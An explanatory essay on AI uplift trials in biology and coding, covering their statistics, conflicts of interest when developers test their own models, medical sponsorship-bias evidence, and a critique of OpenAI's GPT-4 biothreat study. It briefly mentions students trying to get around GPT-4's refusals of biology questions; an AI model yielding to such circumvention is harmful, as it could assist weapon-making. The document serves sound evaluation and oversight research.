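# Why developer-run uplift trials of AI models are hard to interpret independently

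## What an uplift trial measures

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give some participants the system, withhold it from the others, set everyone the same task and compare the results. The systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the task is usually one that a person could misuse, most often in biology. The companies that build the models run or pay for many of these trials, and use the results to help decide how to release a model and what protections to put around it.

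Biology attracts this attention because so much of it is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge, method or equipment can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A technique for growing viruses helps a vaccine laboratory and could also help someone start an outbreak. General-purpose AI raises the same problem, which Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) discusses from a developer's point of view. Scientists already use Anthropic's model, Claude, to organise research data and automate experimental design, and Anthropic worries that a weapon-maker could get similar help. The internet is full of contradictory information, and a web page cannot answer questions when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong. A good enough model could pick out the reliable information and help with the troubleshooting.

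Uplift is the change that access to an AI system causes in people's performance on a task, compared with a stated alternative such as the internet alone. Despite the name, the change can be zero or negative. The term is also used inconsistently, a problem that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out: the UK's AI safety institute ties it to real-world harm by bad actors, while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which is a difference between models rather than a change in people's performance.

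### Why benchmark scores are not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and its score measures only the model's performance. Benchmarks are quick to run, and anyone with access can repeat them on each new model. For some years models scored worse than biologists, so companies could reasonably argue from benchmarks alone that a model which knew less than an expert added little risk. A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that this argument no longer holds. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, and models now beat experts on most such tests.

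A high benchmark score is much harder to interpret. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using the same kind of models, so a high score can overstate how much a model helps a novice. It could also understate the help, since someone who spends hours questioning several models and comparing their answers might get further than a single question would suggest. There is a further gap between answering questions and doing laboratory work, much of which depends on tacit knowledge, the manual and visual skills that people learn by practice and struggle to put into words.

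A model adds nothing, however well it scores, if the person could have done just as well with a search engine. An uplift trial addresses this by including people who have only a search engine.

### The parts of a trial

Every trial starts from a threat scenario, a statement of who might try to do harm and at which step AI might help them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) uses the scenario of a beginner who tries to learn virus-related laboratory skills without a teacher. The scenario limits what the trial can measure, so a trial about a lone beginner provides little information about a funded team of specialists.

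The participants stand in for the attacker in the scenario because researchers cannot recruit real attackers. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, about four-fifths of them undergraduates, and excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques.

Researchers then randomly assign each participant to one of the groups, or arms. If participants chose for themselves, the most skilled and motivated might all pick the AI arm, and nobody could separate the model's help from its users' ability. Random assignment tends to spread these differences evenly, but with ten people per arm, the groups can still end up uneven by chance.

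Participants in the control arm work without the AI system, often with ordinary internet access. The measured uplift depends heavily on what resources they have, because a model that helps a lot compared with no resources may help only slightly compared with a search engine. Search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, warns that control participants may get AI help this way. Some trials therefore try to limit the control arm to the kind of online resources available in 2023. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and AI search summaries both on the network and on the laptops they provided.

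All participants then attempt the same task within the same limits. The task may be to answer a set of hard questions, write a plan, or do laboratory work. Anthropic gave participants in its planning trials up to two days to draft a document. Hong and colleagues ran 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. In either format, the designers have to reduce the scenario to a task that participants can attempt safely and a grader can score.

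Grading should be blind to which arm produced the work, because a grader who expects AI to help may find more merit in the AI-assisted plans. Hong and colleagues mixed samples from both arms before assessing them and kept nearly all staff unaware of which participants were in which arm. Participants always know which arm they are in, because a chatbot has no placebo, so some of the measured effect may come from what they expect the AI to do for them.

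The analysis comes last, although careful researchers fix its rules first and register them publicly. This practice, called pre-registration, makes it hard to pick the most flattering comparison once the data are in. How to treat people who drop out is one such choice, and it can matter. On one task in the trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI arm did better with a P value of 0.059 when the analysis counted all 153 participants, and 0.025 when it counted only the 128 who attended regularly. (The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect; by convention, researchers call a result statistically significant below 0.05.)

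### From scores to a ratio

Researchers usually condense the outcome into one of two ratios. Where graders award points, they compare averages:

ratio of mean scores = mean score in the AI arm ÷ mean score in the control arm

Where each person either passes or fails, they compare proportions:

ratio of success rates = (successes in the AI arm ÷ people in the AI arm) ÷ (successes in the control arm ÷ people in the control arm)

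A value of 1 means no difference between the arms. Either ratio is uncertain because a different sample of participants would have given a different number, and the uncertainty is large when the arms are small.

A hypothetical trial has 10 people per arm. This size is realistic, since Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic's planning trial with groups of 8 to 10. The control arm averages 30 points out of 100 and the AI arm averages 60. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average, is 15 in each arm. The ratio of mean scores is 60 ÷ 30 = 2.0. Calculating an approximate 95% interval for this ratio takes five steps.

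1. Find the standard error of each mean, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people: 15 ÷ √10 ≈ 4.74 points.
2. Express it as a fraction of each mean: 4.74 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.158 for the control arm and 4.74 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.079 for the AI arm.
3. Combine the two: √(0.158² + 0.079²) ≈ 0.177. This is roughly the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio.
4. Take the natural logarithm of the ratio, ln 2.0 ≈ 0.693, and go 1.96 standard errors either way: 0.693 ± 0.347, or 0.346 to 1.040.
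5. Turn the logarithms back into ratios: e^0.346 ≈ 1.4 and e^1.040 ≈ 2.8.

The result is 2.0, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 2.8. The logarithm is there because ratios work by multiplication, so that a doubling and a halving should count as equally far from "no difference". If researchers repeated the trial many times and built an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true ratio. (The figure 1.96 strictly suits larger samples, and a correction for small ones moves the upper end to about 2.9.)

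Reporting only "2.0×" would leave out the uncertainty, since the data are compatible with anything from a 40% improvement to nearly a tripling. If a company had decided in advance that a ratio of 2.5 was the danger line, this trial could not show whether the model was above or below it. Forty people per arm, with the same averages and spread, would narrow the interval to about 1.7 to 2.4.

The ratio also doesn't show how high the scores were. Averages of 5 and 10 out of 100 give 2.0 too, and a plan that scores 10 is presumably useless, so reports should give the raw averages alongside the ratio.

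Pass-or-fail results are even less precise. Suppose 6 of 10 people succeed with the AI and 3 of 10 without it. The ratio is again 2.0, but the corresponding interval runs from about 0.7 to 5.9, so the AI may have reduced people's chance of success. Pass-or-fail scoring also treats a near miss the same as a hopeless attempt. But a pass can represent something concrete, such as a laboratory procedure that worked.

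Statistical power is the probability that a trial of a given size will produce a significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. The effect in the invented trial was very large, at two standard deviations, and ten people per arm would nearly always detect it. If the AI had truly raised the average only from 30 to 40, the same trial would reach significance about three times in ten, and raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 37 people per arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold for new causal claims, a P value below 0.005, which would raise the required number to more than 60 per arm.

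Many uplift trials have too little statistical power to detect a real effect reliably. A comparison of published studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes laboratory trials with 8 and 10 participants, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot, reports that it lacked the power for significant results. Even a large trial can end up underpowered. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power on the assumption that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the main sequence of tasks. Far fewer did in both arms, and the researchers later estimated that they had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. A finding of "no significant uplift" from such a trial is weak evidence that there was no uplift.

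### Three kinds of validity

A large sample does not fix a trial that measures the wrong thing. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a RAND-led interview study, groups such problems under construct, internal and external validity.

Construct validity concerns whether the parts of a trial correspond to the ideas they stand for. For example, the score on a written weapons plan is supposed to represent a person's ability to carry the plan out, but Anthropic itself calls text-based trials imperfect proxies, since they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence.

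A trial has internal validity when only the AI system explains the difference between its arms. If control participants consult a chatbot at home and their scores rise, the gap between the arms shrinks and the trial understates the uplift. When Hong and colleagues surveyed their participants at the end, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasional AI use, and removing them did not change the conclusions.

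External validity is whether a trial's result holds for other people, places and times. Undergraduates paid by the hour in a supervised laboratory may differ greatly from a determined attacker with a year to work. A trial can be designed and run flawlessly and still fail to establish external validity.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for claims that stay within these limits. For the invented trial, the claim would be roughly that, among 20 novices who wrote a plan over two days, access to a named model multiplied the average score by 2.0 (95% interval 1.4 to 2.8) compared with the internet alone, and that any wider claim needs more evidence.

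### How developers use the results

Developers tie safeguards to capability thresholds, and the two leading examples define those thresholds in terms of uplift. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Such a model needs safeguards against misuse before release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its first threshold at models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to produce and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The protections attached to this threshold include automatic filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Neither threshold contains a number, so someone at the company has to judge whether a ratio of 2.0, or 1.4, amounts to "meaningful" or "significant"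 help.

In practice, the decision has often been precautionary. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on these stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, because it could no longer confidently rule out serious uplift. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company's description of the step as "precautionary and provisional". Zhang and colleagues count Anthropic's own uplift trials among the reasons for it. OpenAI likewise treats its recent models as High in biology and chemistry, according to its *GPT-5.6 August update*.

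There is a good argument for not waiting for a trial. The METR researcher, who helped run the trial by Hong and colleagues, notes that developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a rigorous trial takes many weeks and safeguards take months to build.

Trials of the newest models no longer focus on novices. Anthropic already assumes that several of its models pass the first threshold, and its human testers now look for signs of a second, at which a model could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's decision about one model, agreed that the model probably fell short of the second threshold, but objected that the judgement relied on what may have been fewer than ten experts.

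An outsider who wants to check such a decision faces three difficulties. First, the company that hopes to release the model has often designed, funded or published the trial, and it controls much of what anyone else can learn about the trial. Second, participants always use the model with a particular tool stack (instructions, search functions, software tools, an interface, a compute budget and safeguards), and a different stack could have produced a different ratio. Third, developers update, reconfigure and retire their models, sometimes without notice, so even a well-equipped critic may be unable to test the version that participants used.

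## Who designs, pays for, grades and publishes a trial

Running a trial involves paying for it, supplying the model, choosing the scenario and the pass mark, recruiting participants, grading their work, analysing the scores and deciding what to publish. A developer can fill all seven roles, hand some of them to others, or only supply the model. Each role involves choices that no rule settles, and even choices made honestly can change the result substantially.

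### Seven roles

The funder largely determines the size of the trial. With ten people per arm, the invented trial described earlier would detect a rise from 30 to 40 points only about three times in ten, so the likely finding is "no significant uplift" even if everyone acts properly. Funders also influence which questions get studied. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes an analysis of research projects sponsored by the food industry, in which 40% concerned a lack of physical activity and only 10% concerned highly processed foods. Similarly, a company that pays only for trials with novices will learn about uplift only for novices.

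Whoever supplies the model decides which version participants use, which safeguards stay on and when testing can start. A version that refuses many biology questions will probably produce less uplift than one with its safeguards off. A team that receives the model two weeks before release has time for a written test but not for eight weeks of laboratory sessions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders usually get special access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

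Whoever chooses the scenario also chooses what the control arm may use, and the measured uplift depends heavily on that choice. Drug trials have the same weakness, because a drug looks better against a placebo than against a good rival drug. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, a review of 157 trials, found that industry-funded trials more often used a placebo or no comparator.

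The pass mark can matter even more. In the invented trial, the control arm averages 30 points and the AI arm 60, with a standard deviation of 15. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 98% of the AI arm and 50% of the control arm pass at a mark of 30, a ratio of roughly 2. At 50, about 75% and 9% pass, a ratio of roughly 8. At 80, about 9% of the AI arm passes and almost nobody in the control arm does, so a trial with ten people per arm would most likely produce one pass or none, too few to distinguish from chance. The participants and their work are the same in every case. A designer could defend any of these marks, depending on how complete a plan has to be before it is dangerous.

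Recruitment matters because AI doesn't help everyone equally. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, found signs that a coding assistant helped less experienced programmers more. Recruiters who require little prior experience may therefore get a larger uplift than those who require more, and both may describe their participants as "novices".

Blind grading stops graders from deliberately favouring one arm, but the scoring guide can still introduce an unintended bias. Chatbots tend to write long, orderly documents, so a guide that awards points for completeness and structure may reward those qualities even when the plan would fail in practice. A guide that gives zero for any fatal error may remove most of the difference between the arms.

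Analysts then have to decide how to handle dropouts, outliers and unfinished work. Which participants they count can determine whether a result is statistically significant, as the two P values from the trial by Hong and colleagues show.

Finally, someone decides whether and when to publish, and under what headline. A company might run five small trials and publish the two it considers well designed. If surprising results make its staff look harder for design flaws, as they do for most people, the published trials will tend to support what the company expected. Independent bodies also have to choose a headline. METR (2025) says it considered playing down a trial's main result, that AI slowed programmers down, and emphasising the finding that people misjudge how much AI helps them, because it thought that finding was more robust.

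### Telling the types of trial apart

In a developer-run trial, the company chooses the scenario, analyses the data and writes the report. It may hire outsiders for other roles, as Anthropic does for recruitment and grading. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has funded an uplift trial, calls this kind of help "supplementation", meaning that outside experts add knowledge or capacity to the company's own assessment but don't typically check it.

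In a developer-partnered trial, another body runs the study, but the developer contributes money, special model access, staff or advice. In an independent trial, the developer cannot decide the design, the analysis or publication. A university team that uses an ordinary paid subscription and its own grant comes close to complete independence. If the same team needs a model with its safeguards turned off, it depends on the developer for access, and the contract may give the developer a right to review the draft.

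A trial's author list is a poor guide to who had the final say. *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) examined 200 recent trials of drugs, vaccines and devices, all fully funded by industry and published in leading medical journals. An academic was the corresponding author in 96% of them. But the funder took part in the design of 92% and the data analysis of 73%, while academics took part in the analysis of 40%. Academics carried out every stage without the funder or a hired research company in only 8 trials. Of the 80 lead academic authors who answered a survey, 29 said academics had the final say on the design.

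These figures depend on what the papers disclosed. Many used phrases such as "all authors analysed and interpreted the data", which could cover 18 people. Ten of the surveyed academics said that an employee of the funder or of a research company had contributed work but was not named in the publication.

### What medicine has measured about sponsorship

The largest body of evidence on whether sponsorship changes results also comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, brought together 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. (Cochrane is an organisation that reviews and pools medical research.)

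Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report results in favour of the product (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in 100 other studies favoured a treatment, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions matched their results less often (0.83 times as often, 0.70 to 0.98), so part of the difference seems to come from how authors write up their results. The evidence on harms came from four papers and was too imprecise to be of much use. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for favourable results and low for conclusions.

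The usual quality checks would not have caught this. The review found no difference in how studies randomised their patients or followed them up, and sponsored studies were better at blinding. Checklists tend to miss the suspected causes. TranspariMED (2017), a group that campaigns for transparency in clinical trials, picks out two from the review: the framing of the question and selective reporting of favourable results. The review of biologic therapies adds the choice of outcomes that easily reach statistical significance but may matter less to patients.

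A more innocent explanation is that companies mostly pay for large trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work. One way to examine this is to compare effect sizes within groups of trials on the same question. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, did this with data from 2,725 trials. They divided the odds ratio in commercially funded trials by the odds ratio in other trials, so a value below 1 means the commercial trials exaggerated the benefit. The overall figure was 0.95 (interval 0.85 to 1.06), which is compatible with no difference.

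Nejstgaard and colleagues got different results when they separated commercial funding from the funder's possible influence on the trial. Studies of commercial funding alone gave 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17). Studies of trials in which the funder might have influenced the design, conduct, analysis or reporting gave 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), an exaggeration of about 12%. This was a subgroup analysis, and although it was planned, they call for confirmation. The result is consistent with the advice of Rasmussen and Lundh (2018), in *Shining a light on industry collaboration*, that academics should refuse to work with companies that demand control over those stages.

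*Randomised trials in context* cites an analysis of 546 registered drug trials in which 85% of those with an industry sponsor had a favourable outcome, against 50% of those with a government sponsor. Among trials with a non-profit sponsor, the figure was 85% with an industry contribution and 62% without one. These are raw percentages, and the differences may arise because companies contribute to trials of more promising drugs. Still, they are a reason not to treat a developer-partnered trial as independent merely because the report carries another organisation's name.

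### Which way would an AI developer lean?

The comparison with medicine has a serious weakness, because an AI developer may gain from either result. A reader who suspects bias may therefore not know which way to correct for it. In a drug trial, the same reader would know to discount the reported benefit, since a drug maker nearly always wants its drug to work.

A developer can release a model more cheaply if its trial finds low uplift. According to the Frontier Model Forum, crossing a capability threshold triggers requirements for mitigations and further risk assessment. These take money and time, and filters that block legitimate questions can annoy customers. Brundage and colleagues call it a structural conflict of interest that the same company is racing to improve its model and judging whether the model is too risky to release. They also describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow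 the scope of their work or approve a model early.

A developer can also have reasons to want a high uplift result. It suggests that the model is very capable, which appeals to investors and customers. Publishing an alarming result together with the protections the developer has added can also support a reputation for caution. Brundage and colleagues expect rigorous outside audits to help companies win business from governments and regulated industries, and a developer that publishes such a result about its own model may hope for some of the same benefit.

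The result a company prefers could also depend on whether its safeguards are in place. Before the company has built them, a finding of high uplift could delay a launch. Once it has switched them on as a precaution, the same finding is much less of a problem and makes the precaution look justified. Sales staff and safety staff at the same company may also hope for different results.

In medical research, the direction of sponsorship bias may depend on the sponsor's incentives. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of animal studies of a class of cholesterol drugs, found that industry-sponsored studies reported smaller benefits than other studies did. One possible reason is that a company has little to gain from exaggerating a drug's benefits at that stage, since it would then pay for an expensive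 human trial that fails. This is not a general rule. *The relationship between risk of bias criteria, research outcomes, and study sponsorship* found exaggerated benefits and harms in industry-sponsored animal studies of a class of diabetes drugs.

Not knowing the direction of the bias is a practical problem for readers of uplift trials. Suppose the developer's choices could have shifted the invented trial's ratio of 2.0 by a factor of 1.2. If readers knew that those choices had raised the ratio, they could divide by 1.2 to get about 1.7, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.4, whose upper end is just below the danger line of 2.5. Readers who don't know the direction have to allow for both, which widens the range to 1.2 to 3.4. There are far too few uplift trials to estimate the direction as Cochrane did for drugs.

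### Does authorship explain the coding-assistant results?

Trials of AI coding assistants are uplift trials with a harmless task, and they offer a rare chance to compare a vendor's result with an outsider's. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts vendors' claims with "independent randomised measurement", beginning with METR's 2025 trial. GitHub and Microsoft had found that their own product made programmers much faster, whereas METR found that AI made them slower. This difference alone does not show that each result follows from who ran the trial.

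Peng and colleagues, three of whom worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 and asked them to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Among those who finished, the average time was 71 minutes with GitHub Copilot and 161 minutes without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial, in which 16 programmers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they already knew well. Tasks randomly assigned to allow AI took 19% longer, but the programmers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%.

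| | GitHub and Microsoft trial | METR trial |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' stake in the tool | Three of four worked for its makers | None as a vendor |
| Period | May to June 2022 | February to June 2025 |
| Main tool | GitHub Copilot | Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet |
| Participants | Freelancers, about 6 years' coding experience | Regular contributors, about 5 years on the same project |
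| Task | One small program, started from a template | Bug fixes and features in projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code |
| Unit of random assignment | Person | Task |
| Pay | $20 to $160, more for speed | $150 an hour |
| Standard for finished work | Twelve automatic tests, visible to participants | Programmer's own judgement, then usually a colleague's review |
| Measurement of time | Automatic timestamps | Programmers' own reports |
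| Time with AI (95% interval) | 56% less (21% to 89% less) | 19% more (2% to 39% more) |

Any of these differences could have contributed. Becker and colleagues object that the web-server task is unlike most software work and that the models had probably seen many similar programs in training. People who have worked on the same code for five years also have less to learn from an assistant. Paying programmers for speed encourages them to accept the first answer that passes the tests, whereas colleagues on a mature project may demand more. METR's trial was later, so its participants had much better models, which should have helped them. With two trials and this many differences, nobody can attribute the gap to authorship or to any other single cause.

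Outsiders don't regularly find slowdowns, which weakens authorship as an explanation for developers' favourable results. ANZ Bank, a Copilot customer, ran a six-week experiment in which users finished tasks 42% faster, according to *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025). *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's own staff, describes the results of controlled experiments as mostly positive, though a few showed no significant difference or a lot of time spent checking the AI's output.

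METR's later results also differ from its first. METR (2026) reports a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more). *Vibe Coding* calls the returning group's estimate "essentially unchanged", although it went from a slowdown with AI to a speedup.

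Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of any change. Some programmers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Since the missing people and tasks were probably the ones AI helps most, METR thinks the true speed-up was larger. Participants who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to report their time.

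In an exploratory analysis using a different method, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its own technical staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The apparent time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which the researcher treats as a soft upper limit. METR's published results therefore range from a slowdown to a thirteenfold saving, although it has no coding tool to sell. METR may also have leanings of its own. In its survey of AI's effect on the value of people's work (METR, 2026), its own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial.

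Who runs a trial still matters, mainly because they make the choices in the table. A vendor will naturally think of a task that its product handles well. Peng and colleagues published their job advertisement, pay scale and instructions, and warned that the result might not carry over to large collaborative projects. Later users of their 55.8% figure were less careful. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) repeats it in arguing for Copilot's "large and growing benefit", and describes the average share of suggestions that users accept, 30%, as "real productivity gains".

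### The case for testing in-house

Developers have good reasons to run trials themselves. They have the model first, so they can begin testing during training, and they usually know best how to bring out its full ability. The Frontier Model Forum says that its members know their own systems deeply and that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Few people understand both AI elicitation and a field such as biosecurity.

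Security is another reason, because a trial that measures a model's maximum capability may need a version with its safeguards turned off. Each outside laboratory that receives this version adds a place where it could leak or an attacker could steal access to it. Speed also matters, since negotiating a contract with an outside body could use up most of the short time before release.

These arguments are strongest for work that has to happen before release, and some of the constraints are partly the developers' own doing, since they set the release date and decide how early to let others in. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off, in which companies have access but lack credibility, while outsiders without a conflict of interest often lack access. At a 2024 workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024),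 Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that evaluates AI, criticised the way companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told the same workshop that her company already involves outsiders, including government safety institutes and external testers who look for new risks, and noted how hard it is to know which evaluators to trust.

The case for involving the developer also varies by role. Early access and technical knowledge are reasons for a developer to supply the model and help configure it. They are much weaker reasons for it to set the pass mark, grade the answers or analyse the scores, which other people could do without access to the model. Publication is harder to judge, because a full account of a weapons-planning trial could help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues accept that developers should keep some details confidential,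 but an outsider then can't tell whether a company left out a detail because it was dangerous or embarrassing.

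## Two developers' own trials: OpenAI's GPT-4 study and Anthropic's weapons-planning trials

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published uplift trials of their own models, with outside firms doing part of the work. Few other developers have done so. In a 2025 comparison of seven AI companies, the Future of Life Institute credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. The comparison seems to leave out older models, since OpenAI had published a trial of GPT-4 in 2024 and Ho and Berg mention one of Meta's Llama 3.

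The two companies responded to their results in nearly opposite ways. OpenAI found that people with GPT-4 scored higher, but described the uplift as "at most" mild. Anthropic measured a ratio below the maximum it had called acceptable, and switched on stronger safeguards anyway.

### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 100 participants. Fifty were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use the internet alone and the other 25 to use the internet plus GPT-4, then its most powerful model.

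The students used the standard GPT-4, equivalent to the gpt-4-0613 model that OpenAI offered to programmers, while the biologists used a research-only version that answered dangerous biology questions without refusing. For security reasons, neither version could browse the web or use OpenAI's data-analysis tool. OpenAI acknowledges that such tools could have made the model noticeably more useful.

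Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five tasks, one for each stage of making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each task involved a different process and agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a recipe. Participants attempted all five in random order during a supervised session of up to five hours. The limit probably didn't matter much, because only two people ran out of time and the median participant took just over three hours.

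OpenAI compared the arms on five measures:

- accuracy, from 1 to 10, for whether an answer included all the key steps
- completeness, from 1 to 10, for whether it included the details needed to carry out those steps
- innovation, from 1 to 10, for new approaches to the task
- time taken
- difficulty, which participants rated themselves from 1 to 10

An expert from Gryphon Scientific scored the answers without seeing which arm had produced them. A second outside expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI used an automatic grader as a last check.

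The biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than the biologists without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than the students without it. Completeness scores were also higher with GPT-4, by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 points for the students. Innovation scores were low in every group, and the groups did not clearly differ in time taken or self-rated difficulty.

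The expert biologists and the students in OpenAI's GPT-4 study used different versions of the model, which makes it hard to tell whether GPT-4 helped the biologists more. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the biologists', and students spent some of their time trying to get around the safeguards. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25.

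The scores may misstate GPT-4's effect. OpenAI suspects that the length of GPT-4's answers may have inflated the completeness score. Participants who missed an early step got no accuracy credit for later steps in that part of the answer, so, as Walsh (2024) points out, someone with a single early mistake could score about as badly as someone who found nothing useful. Some people in the GPT-4 arms never used the model, which would tend to shrink the measured difference. OpenAI did not adjust for this because it reasoned that real attackers might also ignore a useful tool.

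### The dispute over statistical significance

OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant. According to its appendix, it ran a one-sided t-test for every combination of five measures, five tasks and two groups, which makes fifty tests. A t-test compares two averages, and a one-sided version tests for a difference in only one direction. Even if GPT-4 had no effect, fifty tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce two or three significant results by chance, on average. OpenAI therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. If the correction covered all fifty, a result needed a P value below 0.001 to count as significant.

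This standard is hard to meet with 25 people per arm. The gap between the two averages has to be about 0.47 standard deviations to be significant at a threshold of 0.05, and about 0.92 at 0.001. OpenAI acknowledges in its list of limitations that the study could detect only very large effects.

According to a footnote, the difference would have been statistically significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy, because it would then have had no reason to correct for multiple comparisons.

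Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, objected strongly to the correction in early 2024. It exists to guard against "fishing expeditions", in which a researcher tries many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and reports the one that happens to work. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that access to a language model makes people more accurate. Marcus argued that this called for one test with no correction, and that OpenAI had underreported the risk, probably by accident.

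OpenAI can reasonably reply that it measured five outcomes on five tasks, and that picking out total accuracy after seeing the data is the kind of selection the correction is meant to prevent. Naming total accuracy as the main outcome in advance would have settled the matter, but nothing in the publication indicates that OpenAI did so. OpenAI disclosed the alternative analysis in a footnote, which is where Marcus learned of it. The current appendix also names a statistical test, which Marcus complains was missing, and a second test that gave the same results. OpenAI warns that standard methods are built to avoid false alarms, whereas in this field a missed danger could be far worse. It says in its discussion that the research-only model may increase experts' access to information about biological threats, which is close to Marcus's own view.

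Marcus has the better argument about the headline conclusion. Running fifty tests and correcting for multiple comparisons is a sensible way to find out which tasks GPT-4 helped with, but a poor way to find out whether it helped overall, because it divides the evidence and requires each piece to be convincing on its own. The correction is also stricter than necessary when outcomes rise and fall together, as accuracy and completeness probably did.

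Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a level of concern, and on all five tasks more biologists reached it with GPT-4 than without. Marcus compares this to five coins all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance, but the task results weren't independent as coin flips are, because the same 50 biologists did all five tasks. A few unusually able people in the GPT-4 arm could have raised its results on every task. Marcus also emphasises the fourfold difference on the formulation task, where 4 of 25 biologists reached 8 with GPT-4 and 1 of 25 did without it. But with only five high scorers in total, chance alone would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 arm about one time in six.

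A significant result for total accuracy would not have shown that the effect was large, either. The footnote gives no P value and does not specify which group it refers to. If it refers to the biologists' 0.88-point difference, and the one-sided P value was just below 0.05, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −0.2 to 1.9 points. The lower end is negative because an ordinary 95% interval allows for errors in both directions, while OpenAI tested only for an improvement.

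### Which of OpenAI's conclusions rest on outsiders

OpenAI paid for the study, supplied both versions of the model, analysed the scores and wrote the report. It also wrote the language-model section of the participants' training. Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and the scoring guides, delivered the training and graded the answers.

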